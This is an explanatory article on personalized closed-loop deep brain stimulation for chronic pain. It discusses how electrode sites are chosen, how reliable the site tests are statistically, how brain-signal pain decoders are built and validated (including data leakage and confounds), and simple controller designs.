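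The pain trial also used sham-controlled tests in which neither patients nor assessors knew whether the stimulation was real. According to *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, a preprint from the UCSF team, six patients went through the ten-day stage, and the five who had clinically meaningful relief received permanent devices. Edward Mowery, a heavy-metal musician from New Mexico who took part in the trial, had been in pain since he was 15. His hospital mapping took place in June 2021, according to Shirvalkar (2024) in *Personalized Brain Stimulation for Chronic Pain*.

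### The sites the team chose

After removing the temporary electrodes, the surgeons waited between 19 and 88 days before the second operation, about six and a half weeks on average. The plan was to place two permanent leads in each hemisphere, one for stimulation and one for recording. Leriche and colleagues compared recordings from 17 of the chosen sites:

| Patient | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
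|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caudate, ACC | Thalamus, ACC |
| 2 | None analysed | Thalamus, ACC |
| 3 | Globus pallidus, subgenual cingulate | Thalamus, subgenual cingulate |
| 4 | Caudate, ACC | Thalamus |
| 5 | Caudate, ACC | Thalamus, superior frontal gyrus |

The caudate and the globus pallidus belong to the basal ganglia, and the superior frontal gyrus is the upper ridge of the frontal lobe. Patient 4 had another lead on the right, which the researchers excluded because its contacts had different dimensions.

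Although the search was personalised, the chosen sites were fairly similar across patients. All five patients had a lead in the right thalamus and at least one in the cingulate cortex, and three had one in the left caudate. None of the 17 sites was in the PAG or the insula, although the team had sampled both regions.

One explanation is that chronic pain involves much the same circuit in many people. If so, surgeons might eventually do nearly as well by placing leads in the thalamus and cingulate cortex of every patient. Another is that the team expected these regions to matter and so tested them more thoroughly. The list also combines stimulation sites with recording sites, so although every patient had a lead in the right thalamus, stimulation there may not have relieved pain in all of them.

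Other teams have searched differently. *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain*, from the University of Virginia group, reports on six patients who had temporary electrodes in the insula on both sides for seven days. Confining the search to one structure lets the team test it in more detail, but they will miss a patient's best site if it is elsewhere. *A pilot study of stereoelectroencephalography electrodes in a patient with refractory chronic headache* (2024) describes how Dong, Zhao and colleagues in Beijing placed 14 electrodes in one person with migraine and collected a pain rating every five minutes.

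### Do the permanent electrodes find the same signals?

The two-stage method relies on the assumption that findings from a temporary electrode still hold when surgeons place a different electrode at the same site weeks later. Leriche and colleagues tested part of this assumption by comparing local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of many neurons near an electrode, before and after the second operation.

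The researchers lined up the brain scans from the two stages. In each region, they found the pair of temporary contacts and the pair of permanent contacts whose midpoints were closest together. These midpoints were 2.1 millimetres apart on average, with a range of 0.4 to 4.4, which is about as accurate as this kind of surgery normally gets. But because the researchers chose the closest pairs, the distance can be small even if a lead went too deep or not deep enough, as long as some of its contacts were near where the temporary ones had been. Even an error of 2 millimetres can matter in a region as finely mapped as the sensory thalamus.

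They then calculated the signal's power at each frequency. Brain recordings have a background in which power declines as frequency rises, and rhythmic activity appears as peaks above it. The two recording systems filtered signals differently, so the researchers subtracted the background and compared only the peaks. They also used recordings made at the same pain rating in both stages, so that a difference in pain would not be mistaken for a difference in electrode position.

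In all 17 regions, the main peak from the hospital stage had a counterpart within 1 hertz (one cycle per second) in the permanent recordings. The largest average shift was 0.56 hertz. The comparison used a formal equivalence test, which provides stronger evidence of stability than failing to find a difference.

Even so, matching peaks do not prove that the second lead reached exactly the same tissue. For each main peak in the first recording, the researchers took the nearest peak in the second, which makes a match easier to find. Fifteen of the 17 main peaks also lay between 6 and 10 hertz, so different regions often had similar peak frequencies. In patient 3, the peaks were at 9.0 hertz in the left globus pallidus and 9.2 and 9.4 hertz in the left and right subgenual cingulate, so a lead in the wrong one of these three regions could have produced a matching peak.

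The more informative result is that the whole pattern of peaks differed more when the permanent contacts lay further from the temporary ones (r = 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as expected if small differences in position affect the signal. The correlation was stronger at sites used only for recording (r = 0.73) and close to zero at sites that also delivered stimulation. For the stimulation sites, the paper's abstract gives r = 0.23 and its results section gives 0.12, but only 0.12 fits the reported p-value of 0.76.

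Stimulation may have changed the activity at those sites. The researchers recorded with the stimulator off, but months of intermittent pulses could leave a lasting effect. They cite a study of Parkinson's disease in which a rhythm in the stimulated area was still weaker a year later with treatment paused, but only at the contacts that had delivered pulses. This would be a practical reason to record from one lead and stimulate through another. However, the difference between the groups is tentative, because each group contains only eight or nine regions and the analysis treats regions in the same patient as independent.

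Because the researchers matched recordings for pain, their results show only that a region's rhythm at a given level of pain is much the same after the second operation. The most important question is still open, namely whether the rhythm changes in the same way when pain rises, which a decoder would need, and whether stimulating the site still brings relief.

### Relief from insertion and relief that comes late

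Inserting electrodes can relieve pain even without stimulation, which is a problem for stereo-EEG too. Stereo-EEG uses more electrodes than ordinary DBS, and its ten days of testing fall in the period when this effect is strongest. Sham trials keep the team from crediting the relief to the current, because it is present in both real and sham trials. But the patient may have too little pain left to show whether a site works. If a patient's rating drops from 8 to 2 after surgery, even an excellent site can lower it by only 2 more points, and the team may reject that site.

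The relief can also fade during the stay, which would make sites tested on the first day look better than sites tested on the ninth. This is one reason to randomise the order and spread sham trials across all ten days. Early relief seems to predict a good response to stimulation, so an electrode that relieves pain when it is inserted might mark a useful site. But when a patient has less pain after receiving nine electrodes, nobody can tell which of them is responsible.

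If the pain returns in the weeks between the two operations, after the surgeons have removed the first electrodes, the team knows that the relief was at least not permanent. But the second operation causes new bruising, and in Parkinson's disease the improvement from inserting electrodes can last six months, so the team still has to be careful about early results from the permanent leads.

Slow effects are harder to deal with. Stimulation of the thalamus or the PAG can relieve pain within seconds or minutes, but Shirvalkar and colleagues report that relief from the ACC can take from hours to three days. If relief takes three days to build up and another three to fade, testing one site once would use six of the ten days. Teams test each site for minutes, and so favour sites that work quickly. The UCSF preprint accordingly describes its successful targets as producing rapid relief.

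Rapid relief may not be the best guide to lasting relief. The OCD patient's symptoms improved quickly after clinicians turned on the permanent stimulation, then kept improving for four to six months. Short tests had found useful sites but could not have shown how much each would eventually help. Pain treatment also carries the opposite risk, that a site works during testing but the patient later becomes tolerant. Shirvalkar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew whether relief within minutes or hours predicts long-term benefit.

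### Picking the best of many noisy tests

Testing more sites in a patient raises the chance of finding one that works, but also the chance that a useless site will seem to help. Suppose a team tests 14 sites once each, none of them has any effect, and each has a 10% chance of seeming to help because pain fluctuates. The chance that all 14 correctly show no benefit is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. At least one site will therefore seem to help in about 77% of such patients.

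If a team implanted permanent leads whenever this happened, most patients would pass the hospital stage even if the treatment didn't work. In a group of six, five or more would pass about 58% of the time. UCSF's result of five out of six would be weak evidence for the treatment if it came from single tests. UCSF used blinded sham comparisons, which should make false positives much rarer, though how much rarer depends on how often the team retested each site.

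Repeating the tests helps because a useless site is unlikely to be lucky every time. The table below assumes that the tests are independent and that a useful site would pass any one of them 80% of the time:

| Tests a site must pass | Chance that at least one of 14 useless sites passes | Chance that a particular useful site passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 2 | 13% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 51% |

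Requiring three passes almost eliminates false positives but also rejects the useful site about half the time. It is usually better to repeat the test and average the ratings, so one bad result doesn't disqualify a site.

Averaging also reduces overestimation of the benefit. If a patient's ratings vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 14 ineffective sites will, on average, seem to lower pain by about 2.5 points when each site is tested once. For a patient who starts at 7, that is a 36% reduction, enough to meet the 30% threshold for a response. With ten tests per site, the largest average reduction would be only about 0.8 points.

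Repeating trials does not remove placebo relief, so the team also has to subtract the relief the patient gets from sham stimulation. The stimulator's operator has to know which trials are sham, so Shirvalkar and colleagues recommend keeping the operator out of the patient's sight. Nobody else in the room should know which trials are sham, or even when a trial starts and stops, and ideally the patient enters her ratings alone.

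In *Toward Individualized Deep Brain Stimulation*, Saal, Kadlec and colleagues (2025) used data from 14 stereo-EEG patients, six of whom had chronic pain, to estimate how many trials are needed to test a site. Patients whose ratings varied more on sham also varied more on real stimulation, so a team can begin with about ten sham trials, measure the variation in ratings, and calculate how many real trials it needs. Saal and colleagues recommend about ten trials per site for an effect at least 1.1 times as large as the typical variation. An effect half that size would need about 30.

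Testing one setting ten times at each of 14 sites, with half an hour per trial including rest, would take 70 hours. That is seven hours a day for the whole stay, which leaves no time for anything else. Teams therefore need a quick screen like the one in the OCD trial, followed by repeated tests of the few best sites. The repeated tests should rule out useless sites that pass the screen, but the screen may discard a useful site because of one bad test.

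The final decision should then rest on the repeats alone. The finalists did well in the screen partly through luck, so including those first results would bias their averages upward. A planned trial at the University of Minnesota, listed by MedPath, will compare five pain ratings under each patient's best stimulation with five under sham. That comparison will be fair if researchers collect the five stimulation ratings after choosing the best setting, but biased if they reuse the ratings that led them to choose it.

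A useless site can still pass the repeat tests by chance. If six useless sites reach the final stage and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. To reduce this risk, the team can require stronger evidence for each site, or test the chosen site again after the permanent implant, when only one candidate is left.

### Is the search worth a second operation?

A patient at UCSF may have nine temporary electrodes and then four permanent leads, for up to 13 passes through the brain. Each pass can cause bleeding, although the temporary electrodes are thin, and Shirvalkar and colleagues say that stereo-EEG causes serious bleeding less often than electrode grids laid on the brain's surface. The permanent leads also limit the choice of site, because they need a wider guide tube and more space at the skull. A place that a temporary electrode reached safely may be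 too close to a blood vessel for a permanent lead.

The evidence on infection is mixed. In one hospital's study of Parkinson's patients, 15.3% developed an infection when surgeons left the wires outside the skin before implanting the generator, compared with 4.2% after a single operation. A second study, of 105 patients, found a rate of 2.8% with external wires, and a third found fewer infections with a trial period (3 of 86 patients) than without one (7 of 60). All three studies involved ordinary DBS leads that stayed in place, so their results may not apply to a procedure in which surgeons remove one set of electrodes and insert another.

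Shirvalkar and colleagues also argue that a trial period saves money by avoiding useless implants, but their estimate counts the cost of only one trial for every two patients. They put the cost at their hospital at $34,000 for a seven-day trial and $90,000 for a permanent implant, and calculate a saving of up to $56,000 for every two patients if half go on to an implant. Counting a trial for both patients reduces the saving to $22,000, assuming the implant costs the same after a trial. The saving also shrinks as more patients go on to an implant. If five of six did, as in the UCSF trial, six trial periods would cost $204,000 and avoid one $90,000 operation.

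The case for searching in each patient therefore depends on whether it gives better relief than a standard target would. The UCSF trial compared stimulation at the chosen sites only with sham stimulation, so a positive result could mean either that the search found the right site or that several sites would have worked. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving each patient one lead at the site that did best in hospital and another at a standard target, such as the sensory thalamus, then comparing the two in blinded periods of several months.

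## Decoding pain from implanted electrodes

Researchers also use implanted electrodes to look for pain biomarkers, which are signals that rise and fall with a patient's pain. A decoder is a statistical model that estimates a patient's pain from recorded brain activity. A stimulator that responds to pain needs a working decoder. The evidence that decoders work comes from small groups of patients and depends heavily on how researchers test the model.

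### From a recording to an estimate

Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023), in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, built decoders for the first four pain patients at UCSF, who had electrodes in the ACC and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). They worked in six steps:

1. The patient rates her pain by text message or online form. She then sits quietly and presses a button on a remote control, and the implant stores 30 seconds of local field potential. She repeats this several times a day for months.
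2. The researchers calculate the signal's power at each frequency and average it within six bands: delta (1 to 4 hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12), beta (12 to 30), low gamma (30 to 70) and high gamma (70 to 100).
3. They put every band on a common scale, on which 0 is the patient's own average. Six bands in two regions of both hemispheres give 24 numbers per recording.
4. They label each recording "high pain" or "low pain", depending on which side of the patient's median rating it falls.
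5. They fit a model called linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies each of the 24 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A total above a cutoff means high pain.
6. They test the model on recordings that it was not fitted to.

The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₄x₂₄, where each x is the power in one band at one site and each w is its weight. The weights come from the formula w = S⁻¹(m_high − m_low), where m_high and m_low are the average power values in high-pain and low-pain recordings, and S describes how much the values vary, both individually and together. A band tends to get a large weight if the difference in its power between the two groups is large compared with its usual variation. If delta power in the OFC is lower when the patient is in more pain, its weight will usually be negative.

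A model with 24 weights and only about a hundred recordings can fit noise, so its accuracy on those recordings is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. The UCSF team left out one recording, fitted the model to the others and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for every recording, each time calculating the median rating without the test recording.

Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Suppose a decoder gives three high-pain recordings scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three low-pain recordings scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly flags two of the three high-pain recordings and wrongly flags one low-pain recording. Lowering the cutoff to 0.35 adds the third high-pain recording without adding a false alarm. The ROC curve plots the share of high-pain recordings flagged against the share of low-pain recordings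 flagged as the cutoff falls.

The area under that curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen high-pain recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-pain one. The six recordings form nine such pairs. The decoder ranks eight correctly, but in the ninth it gives the high-pain recording 0.4 and the low-pain one 0.6, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect decoder would give 1.

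To check that an AUC was unlikely to be due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the high and low labels, refitted the model and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled models that did better than the real one.

### Four patients recorded at home

Three of the four patients in the UCSF study had pain after a stroke, and the fourth had phantom pain after a leg amputation. They rated their pain over 78 to 184 days, with an average rating of 7.8 out of 10. The recordings were the first to track chronic pain inside the brain during daily life. Earlier brain-scan studies of chronic back pain had relied on one visit or a few visits over a year.

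| Patient | Pain | Recordings | Best AUC for chronic pain | Best AUC for heat pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, woman, 58 | Left side, after a stroke | 89 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2, woman, 63 | Phantom right leg | 137 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3, man, 56 | Right side, after a stroke | 234 | 0.72 | Not significant |
| 4, man, 59 | Right side, after a stroke | 452 | 0.80 | Not significant |

Patient 1 had electrodes in only one hemisphere. The AUCs for chronic pain are all better than chance, but a decoder with an AUC of 0.72 still ranks more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

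These results also come from the best of up to nine models per patient, each using a different combination of regions and hemispheres, and the team did not correct the p-values for the number of models. In patients 2, 3 and 4, eight of the nine models beat chance, so picking the best one may exaggerate the accuracy but cannot explain the whole result. In patient 1, only one of three models beat chance. Correcting for the three models raises its p-value from 0.016 to 0.048, which is barely significant.

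Shirvalkar and colleagues also report that when the decoder indicated high pain, it was right 83% to 93% of the time. These figures look better than the AUCs, but they depend on how common high-pain recordings were. The decoder caught at most 84% of high-pain recordings (sensitivity) and correctly classified at most 82% of low-pain ones (specificity). If half of the recordings had been high-pain, a decoder that reached both maximums would have been right only about 82% of the time when it indicated high pain (0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.18)). High-pain recordings therefore probably outnumbered low-pain ones, perhaps because many whole-number ratings tied with the median. If so, a decoder that called every recording high-pain would also do well on this measure.

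The team had first tried to predict the exact rating, with poor results. For pain intensity on the NRS, the models explained at most about 10% of the variation in any patient's ratings, and some did worse than a model that always predicts the average. The researchers suggest that people may not experience pain in even steps, so two categories capture it better than the scale's eleven. Sorting recordings into two groups is also easier.

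In patient 4, the decoder separated high from low scores on a short form of the McGill Pain Questionnaire with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.80 for his NRS ratings and 0.62 for the same questionnaire in patient 3. The 0.995 seems almost too good. The questionnaire covers 15 qualities of pain and may be a better measure than the NRS. But if his scores shifted slowly over the months, any brain signal that happened to drift over the same period would predict them very well. The researchers saw no clear trend in the recordings, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

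### Chronic pain and heat pain

Signals from the OFC on the side of the brain opposite the pain were enough alone to decode chronic pain in all four patients. In the models that used every electrode, delta power had a larger weight in this region than in the ACC. The OFC helps to evaluate rewards, punishments and expectations, and surgeons have rarely considered it as a target for pain. Decoding from the ACC was often nearly as accurate. The ACC was also the best single region for decoding pain unpleasantness, which only patients 3 and 4 rated (AUCs of 0.69 and 0.84). This fits its long association with the emotional side of pain.

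The researchers then tested whether the same signals track brief pain caused by heat. They held a heated probe next to the painful area, or on the same part of the other side of the body, at five temperatures between 34 and 48 degrees Celsius. The patient rated the pain three seconds after the probe reached its target temperature. They could decode heat pain only in patients 1 and 2, only on the side with chronic pain, and only with models that included signals from the anterior cingulate cortex. The chronic-pain decoder worked on the heat trials only in patient 2, the only patient who had not had a stroke.

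The heat data are too limited to show that the OFC handles chronic pain and the ACC handles acute pain. Each patient completed between 13 and 25 usable trials on the affected side, and the p-values for the two best AUCs were 0.045 and 0.037 before any correction for the number of models. The failures in patients 3 and 4 could be due to the small number of trials.

The study also reports that chronic pain was associated with sustained changes in power, lasting 4.4 seconds on average, and heat pain with brief changes of about half a second. The researchers measured these durations by averaging the high-pain and low-pain recordings separately and timing how long one average stayed above the other. An average of ten heat trials is noisier than an average of fifty or a hundred home recordings, and noisier averages cross more often, which shortens the measured durations. Some of the difference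 may therefore come from the amount of data. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of recordings of equal length.

### How much do patients share?

The UCSF team fitted a separate model to each patient, and the frequency bands that mattered most differed from patient to patient. In all four, the OFC on the side opposite the pain was a useful place to record. The comparison of delta weights didn't account for whether each weight was positive or negative, so it doesn't establish that pain changes the OFC in the same way in everyone.

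Recording from more brain sites has not revealed a pain signal common to all patients. In *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, Saal, Khambhati and colleagues (2026) distinguished high from low pain using several days of stereo-EEG from dozens of brain structures in six patients with chronic neuropathic pain. The median AUC was 0.72, and five of the six decoders beat chance. The signals useful for decoding were spread widely through the brain and differed greatly between patients.

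When the researchers grouped the sites into large networks, beta activity was most informative in the default mode network, which is active when attention turns inward, and high gamma activity was most informative in the salience network, which responds to things that demand attention. Recording from dozens of structures in the stereo-EEG patients gave about the same accuracy as recording from two in the UCSF patients, but the stereo-EEG patients had days rather than months to supply ratings.

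Brain scans suggest that chronic pain varies more between people than pain from a stimulus does. Neuroscience News' *AI Decodes the “Brain Fingerprint” of Chronic Pain* describes personal decoders, based on connections across the whole brain, that did not work when applied to other participants. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* (2019) describes a scalp EEG decoder for painful laser pulses that lost little accuracy on new people, with 86.3% within people and 80.3% between them. A laser pulse is the same event for everyone and starts at a known moment, whereas chronic pain differs in its cause, its location and how many years the person has adapted to it. For now, each new patient has to supply enough pain ratings to train a decoder from scratch.

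### Intensity and unpleasantness in the insula

In *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain*, published in August 2026, Chang-Chia Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia looked separately for signals of pain intensity and unpleasantness. Their six patients, aged 43 to 79, had lived with pain on one side of the body for three to 16 years. Each morning in hospital, patients rated the intensity and unpleasantness of their pain, then lay quietly with their eyes open for five minutes of recording. The team collected 34 days of recordings, four to seven per patient.

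The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which estimates one relationship for the whole group but compares each patient only with her own average. The clearest signals came from the posterior insula on the side opposite the pain. Alpha power there rose by 0.60 decibels, or about 15%, for each extra point of pain intensity. This relationship accounted for about 33% of the day-to-day variation within patients. Beta power rose by 0.57 decibels, or about 14%, for each extra point of unpleasantness, which accounted for about 19%.

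Tracking both the intensity and the unpleasantness of pain with one electrode would be useful, but the alpha and beta signals overlap. Beta power also rose with intensity, and alpha power had a weaker link with unpleasantness that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Patients' ratings of intensity and unpleasantness tended to move together, and Liu and colleagues mostly analysed them in separate models, so the team doesn't claim that the two bands encode different things.

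The 33% describes how closely the model fits the days used to build it. The team did not try to predict pain on new days, so the figure does not show how well a decoder would work. The number of independent observations is also small. The published statistics imply that each of the two main results rests on about 50 power values from 34 days, so on some days two or more recording sites must have shared one pain rating. Unless the model allows for this, the result will look more certain than it is.

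The week in hospital adds difficulties that the UCSF patients did not have at home. Power drifted over the week, with theta power falling by about 0.77 decibels a day, more than alpha power changed with each point of pain. The researchers adjusted for linear drift, which would not remove any nonlinear drift. Clinicians were also test-stimulating the insula that week. The team waited at least 30 minutes after stimulation before recording, but relief can last longer than that, and stimulation that lowered a patient's pain might separately have changed her brain rhythms.

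These reservations matter less if other teams find the same two signals in new patients. Liu and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say they need to be replicated in this way.

### Pain in Parkinson's disease and epilepsy

Far more people have electrodes in their brains for Parkinson's disease or epilepsy than for pain, and many of them also have pain. *Wirelessly transmitted subthalamic nucleus signals predict endogenous pain levels in Parkinson's disease* (Reza, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that surgeons often stimulate to treat movement symptoms. Eleven patients in Osaka described 31 pains, such as an ache in the lower back, and rated each one repeatedly in the days after surgery.

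Only eight of the 31 pains were suitable for decoding. The researchers left out seven because the patient had an electrode on only one side, and 16 because the median did not divide the ratings into reasonably equal groups. Decoding beat chance for four of the eight, with accuracies between 69% and 86%. The researchers had linked all four to the Parkinson's disease itself. Brain activity might have tracked those pains directly, or tracked stiffness or falling dopamine levels that made them worse.

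In epilepsy patients, researchers can record from many brain regions during pain not caused by nerve damage. Huang, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Naturalistic acute pain states decoded from neural and facial dynamics*, decoded high and low states of everyday acute pain in 12 such patients. The pattern stayed stable for hours and changed when pain began or eased. This is encouraging for continuous pain tracking, though acute pain in hospital differs from pain that has lasted for years.

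In *Characterization of spatiotemporal dynamics of binary and graded tonic pain in humans*, Caston, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 20 epilepsy patients to rest a hand on a heated surface for ten seconds and then rate the pain. As the heat began, activity in the ACC, the OFC, the hippocampus, the striatum and other regions predicted the rating. At the end of the stimulus, only activity in the amygdala and the fusiform gyrus did. If the predictive regions also change between the start and end of a chronic pain flare, a decoder trained on one phase may miss the other. However, the researchers measured accuracy on the same trials they had used to fit the models, so their results are weaker evidence of prediction than those of the UCSF study.

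### When test data leak into training

Pain ratings taken close together tend to be similar, and so do brain recordings, so a decoder can look accurate when it has learned nothing about pain. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 8 all day on Monday and at 6 all day on Tuesday, and beta power is higher on Monday because the tissue around the electrode is still healing. A model trained on data from Monday morning and Monday evening will correctly label Monday afternoon as high-pain, but only because the recordings resemble others from the same day.

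This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. Leaving out one recording at a time offers little protection, because the recordings on either side of it stay in the training data. The UCSF team therefore ran a second test that also left out the three recordings before and the three after, about a day in each direction. Every model that used an electrode opposite the pain still beat chance in patients 2, 3 and 4, but none did in patient 1.

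Shirvalkar and colleagues attribute that failure to the loss of training data, but for most test recordings the stricter method reduces the training set only from 88 recordings to 82. Leakage may well have contributed to the original result, so patient 1 is best counted as undecided.

A one-day gap between training and test recordings is also short. Pain in patients 1 and 3 tended to rise and fall over about three days, so recordings from the same bad spell could end up in both the training and test sets. Training on the past and testing on the future is a better safeguard, and it matches how a doctor would use a decoder. When the team trained on the first 70% of each patient's recordings and tested on the last 30%, the AUC was near 0.9 in patients 2, 3 and 4. This is the strongest evidence in the study, though it is odd that the harder test gave a better score. The last 30% is only about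 41 recordings in patient 2, and a run of unusually clear highs and lows could have raised the score.

Shuffling the labels breaks up the slow rise and fall of the pain ratings, so a decoder can outperform models trained on shuffled labels just by tracking that drift. Researchers can instead shift the whole series of ratings by several days relative to the recordings, which keeps the drift but removes the true match between pain and brain activity.

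The risk of leakage between training and test data is greatest when researchers cut each recording into pieces. In *PAINDECOG*, Sidharth, Sathish and colleagues (2025) took five minutes of brain activity around each pain rating in epilepsy patients recovering from surgery and divided it into thirty ten-second windows, so sixty ratings yield 1,800 examples. If a researcher assigns these windows to training and testing at random, almost every test window will have neighbours from the same five minutes in the training set. Sidharth and colleagues avoided this by holding out all the windows from a rating together. With this split, results for two of their three main patients were mostly close to chance, and the third reached 76% at best.

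### Ratings as the only standard

Every decoder described here is trained and tested on patients' pain ratings. Researchers have no other measure of pain to check the ratings against, so if a patient uses the scale erratically, the decoder will seem inaccurate even if the brain signal is good. The UCSF team tried to limit this problem by training patients with a written description of each number. In the two patients who used both the NRS and a sliding scale, the two measures agreed closely. This shows that the patients were consistent from one moment to the next, but not that a rating of 8 still meant the same level of pain months later.

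At UCSF, patients usually rated their pain just before the recording began. A patient who has just rated her pain a 9 may spend the next 30 seconds thinking about it. The OFC takes part in evaluation and expectation, so its activity could reflect the patient's judgement of her pain as well as the pain itself. Researchers could separate the two by having the implant record at random times without warning and asking for a rating only afterwards.

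Splitting the ratings into high and low discards much of what the patient reported. If a patient's median falls between 7 and 8, ratings of 7 and 8 go into different groups, while 8 and 10 go into the same one. The UCSF patients said that a one-point difference was meaningful to them, but a decoder that separates 7 from 8 is of limited use if it cannot distinguish a bearable 8 from an unbearable 10.

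The way pain ratings are split into two classes can affect which patient's pain seems decodable. Sidharth and colleagues tried three splits: any pain above 3 against the rest, severe pain of 7 or more against the rest, and low against high with the middle ratings removed. With band power as the input, one type of model scored 52%, 68% and 55% on these splits in their first patient. Another type scored 73%, 55% and 73% in the third patient. A team should fix the split before looking at the results. Removing the middle ratings also makes the task artificially easy, since a patient at home will spend time at 4, 5 and 6.

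### Mood, sleep, drugs and time of day

A decoder can also be accurate, even when its training and test data are properly separated, because it detects something that accompanies pain rather than pain itself. After a bad night, a patient may be both drowsy and in more pain, and drowsiness increases slow brain rhythms. A decoder that learned to detect drowsiness would raise false alarms when she was tired but comfortable, and miss pain when she was wide awake.

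Mood is a particular concern when decoding pain from the OFC, because stimulating the OFC can improve mood in people with depression. The UCSF study excluded patients with active or untreated depression, but ordinary low mood still varies with pain. Shirvalkar and colleagues accept that their models may detect arousal or attention, and argue that arousal may be part of pain because pain alerts a person to danger. That is a reasonable account of pain, but a decoder that relies on arousal could still classify excitement or fright as pain.

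Opioids can confound pain decoding because they reduce pain and also change beta and gamma activity in several of the regions that researchers record from. The UCSF and Virginia teams kept patients' doses steady, which prevents a change of prescription from driving the result. Each dose still wears off during the day, so a recording taken just before the next tablet may reflect both more pain and less drug in the brain. The Virginia team also recorded at the same time each morning, which should remove most of this effect, but their results don't cover how the signals behave at other times of day.

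The UCSF researchers recorded brain activity from morning to evening, and every patient's pain followed a daily cycle. They found no significant correlation between that cycle and the daily pattern in any power band. However, some of the correlations were above 0.5, and with readings only every three hours, the test could easily have missed a real one.

A direct test for confounding is to see how well the suspected confounders predict pain by themselves. The Osaka team trained separate models on patients' ratings of mood and fatigue. These models predicted two of the eight pains, neither of which could be decoded from brain activity. For the pains that were decoded from brain activity, the next step would be to combine brain activity, mood, fatigue, time since the last dose and hours of sleep in one model, then check whether removing brain activity makes its predictions worse. If it doesn't,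 a questionnaire could predict those pains equally well without surgery.

### Why a biomarker may track pain without causing it

Even if a decoder passes all these tests, this shows only that the signal is correlated with pain. The AUC would be the same whether the signal helps to produce the pain, the pain produces the signal, or something else produces both.

In the insula recordings, alpha power was higher on days of worse pain. Alpha rhythms often accompany inhibition in the cortex, and Liu and colleagues speculate that the increase may be a response that limits the pain. If so, suppressing alpha power as a treatment would make the pain worse. But changes in attention could explain the finding equally well.

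A decoder's weights are also a poor guide to causes. Suppose activity in the OFC reflects both pain and drowsiness, while activity in the ACC reflects only drowsiness. Subtracting ACC activity from OFC activity gives a cleaner measure of pain, so the best decoder will give the ACC a large negative weight even though the ACC carries no information about pain. At UCSF, however, power in the most important bands differed between high and low pain in the direction of the weight's sign for about three-quarters of the recording time, so most of those weights probably reflect a real difference, though its cause remains unknown.

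A region can be a good stimulation target even if it has no biomarker for pain. Stimulating the PAG may relieve pain whether or not its rhythms vary with the patient's pain ratings. The Virginia team proposes sensing pain in the posterior insula but stimulating another region, partly because stimulating the posterior insula can cause unpleasant sensations.

To find out whether a signal contributes to pain, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the pain changes. They could test two stimulation settings that feel the same to the patient, one that reduces the signal and one that leaves it unchanged, in random order and without telling the patient which is on. If the pain falls only when the signal does, the signal is more likely to be part of the cause. This would not be conclusive, because stimulation strong enough to change one signal will usually change others.

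## Turning a pain decoder into a controller

A decoder estimates a patient's pain. To treat the pain, a device also needs a controller, a set of rules that turns the estimate into a stimulation setting. A closed-loop stimulator repeatedly records brain activity, estimates the pain state and uses these rules to adjust the stimulation. Each new recording includes the effects of the stimulation, which causes many of the engineering problems.

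Open-loop stimulation also involves feedback, but only when the patient sees her clinician. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) calls this having a human "in the loop". With an automatic controller, the human is "on the loop", which means the clinician chooses the rules, sets limits on the stimulation and checks the logs, while the device makes adjustments between visits.

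A controller's setpoint is its target value. Shirvalkar and colleagues suggest using the patient's pain-free brain activity as the setpoint, but nobody can record this in a patient who is always in pain. A more practical setpoint is the brain activity that accompanies the patient's milder pain. Shirvalkar and colleagues also don't want to remove all pain, because pain warns of injury.

Some closed-loop stimulators for chronic pain are already on sale, but they stimulate the spinal cord and do not detect pain. Marks and colleagues explain that these devices measure how strongly nerve fibres respond to each pulse, then adjust the next pulse to keep the response constant when the patient coughs or changes posture. This keeps the dose steady whether or not it relieves the pain.

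### Thresholds, scaling and schedules

The simplest controller turns stimulation on when the decoder's score rises above a threshold and off when it falls below. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the score, read once a minute, is 55, 62, 58, 63, 57, 64 and 45. The stimulator would switch six times in six minutes, although the patient's pain may hardly have changed until the last reading.

A second threshold prevents most of this switching. If stimulation starts above 60 but stops only below 50, the same scores turn it on once and off once. The range between the thresholds is a dead band, in which the device leaves stimulation unchanged. However, stimulation may continue for a while after the pain has eased.

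A proportional controller instead scales the amplitude with the decoder's score. It might add 0.05 milliamperes for every point above 50, so a score of 62 would give 0.6 milliamperes and a score of 90 would give 2. This works only if the decoder can estimate how severe the pain is, which the UCSF models could barely do. With a decoder that weak, the amplitude would mostly follow noise.

Proportional control also depends on more stimulation giving more relief. But Marks and colleagues warn that in the hippocampus, an amplitude slightly above the useful range can provoke abnormal activity instead of suppressing it. For pain, a dead band seems the better choice until decoders improve.

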